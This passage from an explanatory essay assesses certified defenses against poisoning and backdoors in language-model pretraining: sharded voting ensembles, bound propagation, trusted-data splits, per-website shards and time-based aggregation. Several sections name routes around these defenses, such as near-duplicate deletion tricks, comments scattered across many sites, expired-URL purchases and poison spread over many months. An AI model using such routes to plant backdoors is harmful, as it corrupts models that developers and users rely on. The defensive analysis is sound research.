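| 501 | 30 billion | 1.5 billion | 2.48 | 8% | 250 |
| 5,001 | 3 billion | 150 million | 3.28 | 4% | 2,500 |

The rows for the largest models are extrapolations, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters. Voting would probably improve somewhat on the individual models, but on ImageNet it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Larger models wouldn't fix the shortage of text either. The formula gives a loss of 2.17 even for an infinitely large model trained on 30 billion tokens.

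Computation is a smaller problem than data. Together, the 501 small models have about as many parameters as the single large one, so they need similar storage and computation per generated token. Training them takes about 1/500 of the computation, because each token passes through a much smaller model. If the developer instead made each of the 501 models as large as the single model, training would take about as much computation as training the single model, but storage and computation per generated token would increase 501-fold. At two bytes per parameter, storage would rise from 1.5 to about 750 terabytes.

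In either case, voting on every token would slow down generation. The models' votes may also differ more than those of the 500 models that Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned, which all started from the same pretrained model.

The developer also has to keep the training runs separate, which is difficult with ordinary pretraining pipelines. Many remove near-duplicates across the whole dataset. An attacker could post a slightly altered copy of a clean document and cause the pipeline to delete the original. If the two documents belong to different shards, one insertion changes both shards. Quality filters and the tokenizer would create a similar problem if the developer built them from suspect data.

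### Why a constant attack size helps

If an attacker controls a fixed share of the documents, collecting more data doesn't help a voting defense. When that share is 0.1%, the ensemble needs about 2,000 shards of 500 documents each for a dataset of a million documents, and about two million shards of the same size for a billion.

If the attack stays at 250 documents, 501 shards are enough for a dataset of any size, so each shard grows with the data. The predicted gap in loss between the single model and a member of the ensemble is 0.67 at 15 trillion tokens. With 100 times as much text, the gap would shrink to about 0.17. The Lethal Dose Conjecture describes the same relationship, in which the tolerable amount of poison grows in proportion to the dataset.

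The ensemble would probably withstand far more poisoned documents than its certificate guarantees. DPA's certificate is calculated as if one document were enough to take over a model, but in the experiments of Souly and colleagues 100 were not enough. Each of the 501 models would be within the range of sizes they tested. An attacker would probably need more than 25,000 documents to plant the same backdoor in 251 of them.

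If the pattern holds for larger models, even five models might stop an attack with 250 documents. The attacker has to change the votes of three models and can put at most 83 documents into each of their shards. According to the table, this ensemble would lose little quality. But Souly and colleagues tested only a few designs of poisoned document, and a better one might need fewer copies. A proof would have to show that up to 83 poisoned documents in a model's shard can't change its vote, which is the kind of guarantee bound propagation is designed to give.

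### Bounds on a full pretraining run

A constant attack size helps bound propagation less than it seems to, because AGT's budget applies to every batch. Souly and colleagues ran their language-switching test on Pythia, an open model trained on 142,000 batches. Suppose a developer scatters 250 poisoned examples at random over those batches. The chance that any three land in the same batch is about 1 in 8,000, so a budget of two per batch would almost certainly cover the attack. But AGT would then compute bounds for an attacker who can poison two examples in every batch, or 284,000 in total.

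The running time might be manageable. Sosnin and colleagues estimate that plain intervals multiply the computation by only about four, although CROWN would be far too slow for such wide layers. A program could save memory by processing the examples one by one. With a budget of two, it would need to keep only six numbers per parameter: two running totals and the two most extreme values at each end.

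But the bounds would be useless. The longest run in AGT's experiments had about 205 steps. To keep the parameter interval from growing more than tenfold over 142,000 steps, each step could widen it by at most 0.0016%. In the earlier example with one parameter, every step multiplies the width by 1 plus the learning rate. Even with a learning rate of 0.0001, the width would grow by a factor of about 1.5 million over the full run. A large language model also has dozens of layers, each of which loosens the bounds within every step.

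Large language models are usually transformers, and their attention operation adds to the difficulty. For each token, the network computes a score for each earlier token by multiplying two lists of activations. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses the weights to average information from those tokens. In AGT, both lists would contain intervals, so their products would be wider still.

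Softmax makes this worse because interval arithmetic bounds each attention weight separately, as it does with class probabilities. If the scores of 1,000 tokens can each lie anywhere between −5 and 5, each attention weight has an upper limit of 0.957. These limits add up to 957, although the actual weights must sum to 1. A better method could use the fact that an average can't lie outside the range of the values being averaged, but the backward pass would still need bounds on how every attention weight responds to every score.

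Transformers also rescale their activations by dividing by a measure of their size. Dividing by an interval that contains zero gives no finite bounds. A small constant keeps the divisor above zero, but the quotient can still be very large. Sosnin and colleagues note that their method never needs to divide by an interval, and their experiments cover only fully connected networks and small convolutional ones.

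Exact optimization would avoid much of this looseness, but it is infeasible because it needs a binary variable for each ReLU neuron at each token. A model with 24 layers of 8,192 ReLU neurons each, trained on 30 billion tokens, would need about six quadrillion of these variables.

### Certifying only the later stages

A developer can apply AGT to the last layers of a network and treat the earlier layers as fixed. Sosnin and colleagues did this with film reviews. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to turn each review into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on these lists to tell positive reviews from negative ones. AGT bounded how much the training reviews could affect each prediction, so the researchers could add less noise to protect the reviewers' privacy. The bounds don't cover the text that GPT-2 was trained on.

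Certified fine-tuning has the same gap, because every model in the ensemble starts from the same pretrained network. Clean fine-tuning might remove a backdoor by itself, but the evidence is mixed. The backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues survived three stages of clean post-training, while much of the bias planted by Graf and colleagues disappeared.

The developer could instead divide only the text it doesn't trust. All 501 models would start from one model trained on trusted text, then continue training on separate shards of the rest. DPA's proof would still hold because the attacker can't change the trusted text. If a third of the 15 trillion tokens were trustworthy, each model would train on those 5 trillion tokens and 20 billion untrusted ones. The untrusted text would add so little to each model that the developer might do almost as well without it.

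It's also hard to decide which data to trust. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

### One vote per website

DPA could also assign text to shards by website name, so that all pages from one site go to the same shard. The vote count stays the same, but a radius of 250 would cover 250 corrupt websites, however many pages each contributes. It would also cover 250 single documents on different sites, so the guarantee is at least as strong as before.

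The drawback is that the shards become very uneven. All of Wikipedia would go to one model, and the other 500 would train without it. The same would happen with any large site for programming questions or scientific papers. The models would learn different things, so their predictions would agree less often, which lowers the radius.

This method works best against an attacker who owns a few sites and fills them with poisoned text. An attacker can get around it by posting comments on many unrelated sites that they don't own. At the success rate estimated by Graf and colleagues, attempts on a million pages would put about 1,300 poisoned pages into the training data. If these came from more than 250 sites, the certificate would no longer apply.

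### Limiting when the attacker acts

An attacker who can post 250 documents can often post 25,000, but can't go back and post them earlier. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore limit when an attack can start and how long it can last, but allow any number of poisoned examples. They measure an attack's earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time between the first and last poisoned example. Their main assumption is that the attacker can't backdate anything.

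Their method, temporal aggregation, trains one model in each period, such as a month, on the data from the last $n$ periods. The latest $k$ models vote. If the attack began at most $\tau$ periods ago, it can have affected only the newest $\tau$ models. Let $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ be the votes that the winner $c$ and another class $c'$ get from the older models. The prediction is safe if, for every $c'$,

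$$v_c\ge v_{c'}+\tau+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$$

Suppose 24 monthly models classify a headline and the attack began eight months ago. If the 16 older models cast 13 votes for "politics" and 3 for "travel", "politics" wins even if the newest eight all vote for "travel", which would then have 11 votes. An attack that lasted $\tau$ periods and then stopped can affect up to $\tau+n-1$ consecutive models, because each model uses $n$ periods of data. The program checks every possible starting point for the attack.

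Wang and Feizi tested this on HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, which belong to 41 categories. For each month, they trained a simple classifier on features from RoBERTa, an existing language model. With 24 monthly classifiers, a sizable share of predictions was provably safe from attacks that began at most 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted at most 6 to 9 months. Accuracy stayed close to the 54% of a single classifier trained on the latest month. The method adds little training for a developer who already updates the model every month, since the old classifiers can be reused.

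Headlines suit this method unusually well because old ones were of little use. Training on the last 12 months instead of only the last month lowered accuracy by about a point. In pretraining, more text usually helps, so dividing it by date would lower quality. But a certificate based on time needs fewer models than one against 250 documents. With 25 periods of 600 billion tokens each, the predicted loss is 2.01, compared with 2.48 for 501 shards. If each period were a month and all the models agreed, the certificate would cover an attack that began up to 12 months before the end of data collection, even if it added millions of documents.

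The dates have to be reliable, which rules out some common ways of collecting data. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Graf and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker could buy expired addresses on such a list. A developer who downloaded the pages afterward would get new text under an old date. The date therefore has to be the day someone saved the text itself.

An attacker can still exceed the certificate's limit with very few documents by spreading them over time. If 25 models each train on a different month of text and then vote, the certificate can't cover an attack that puts one poisoned document in each of 13 months.
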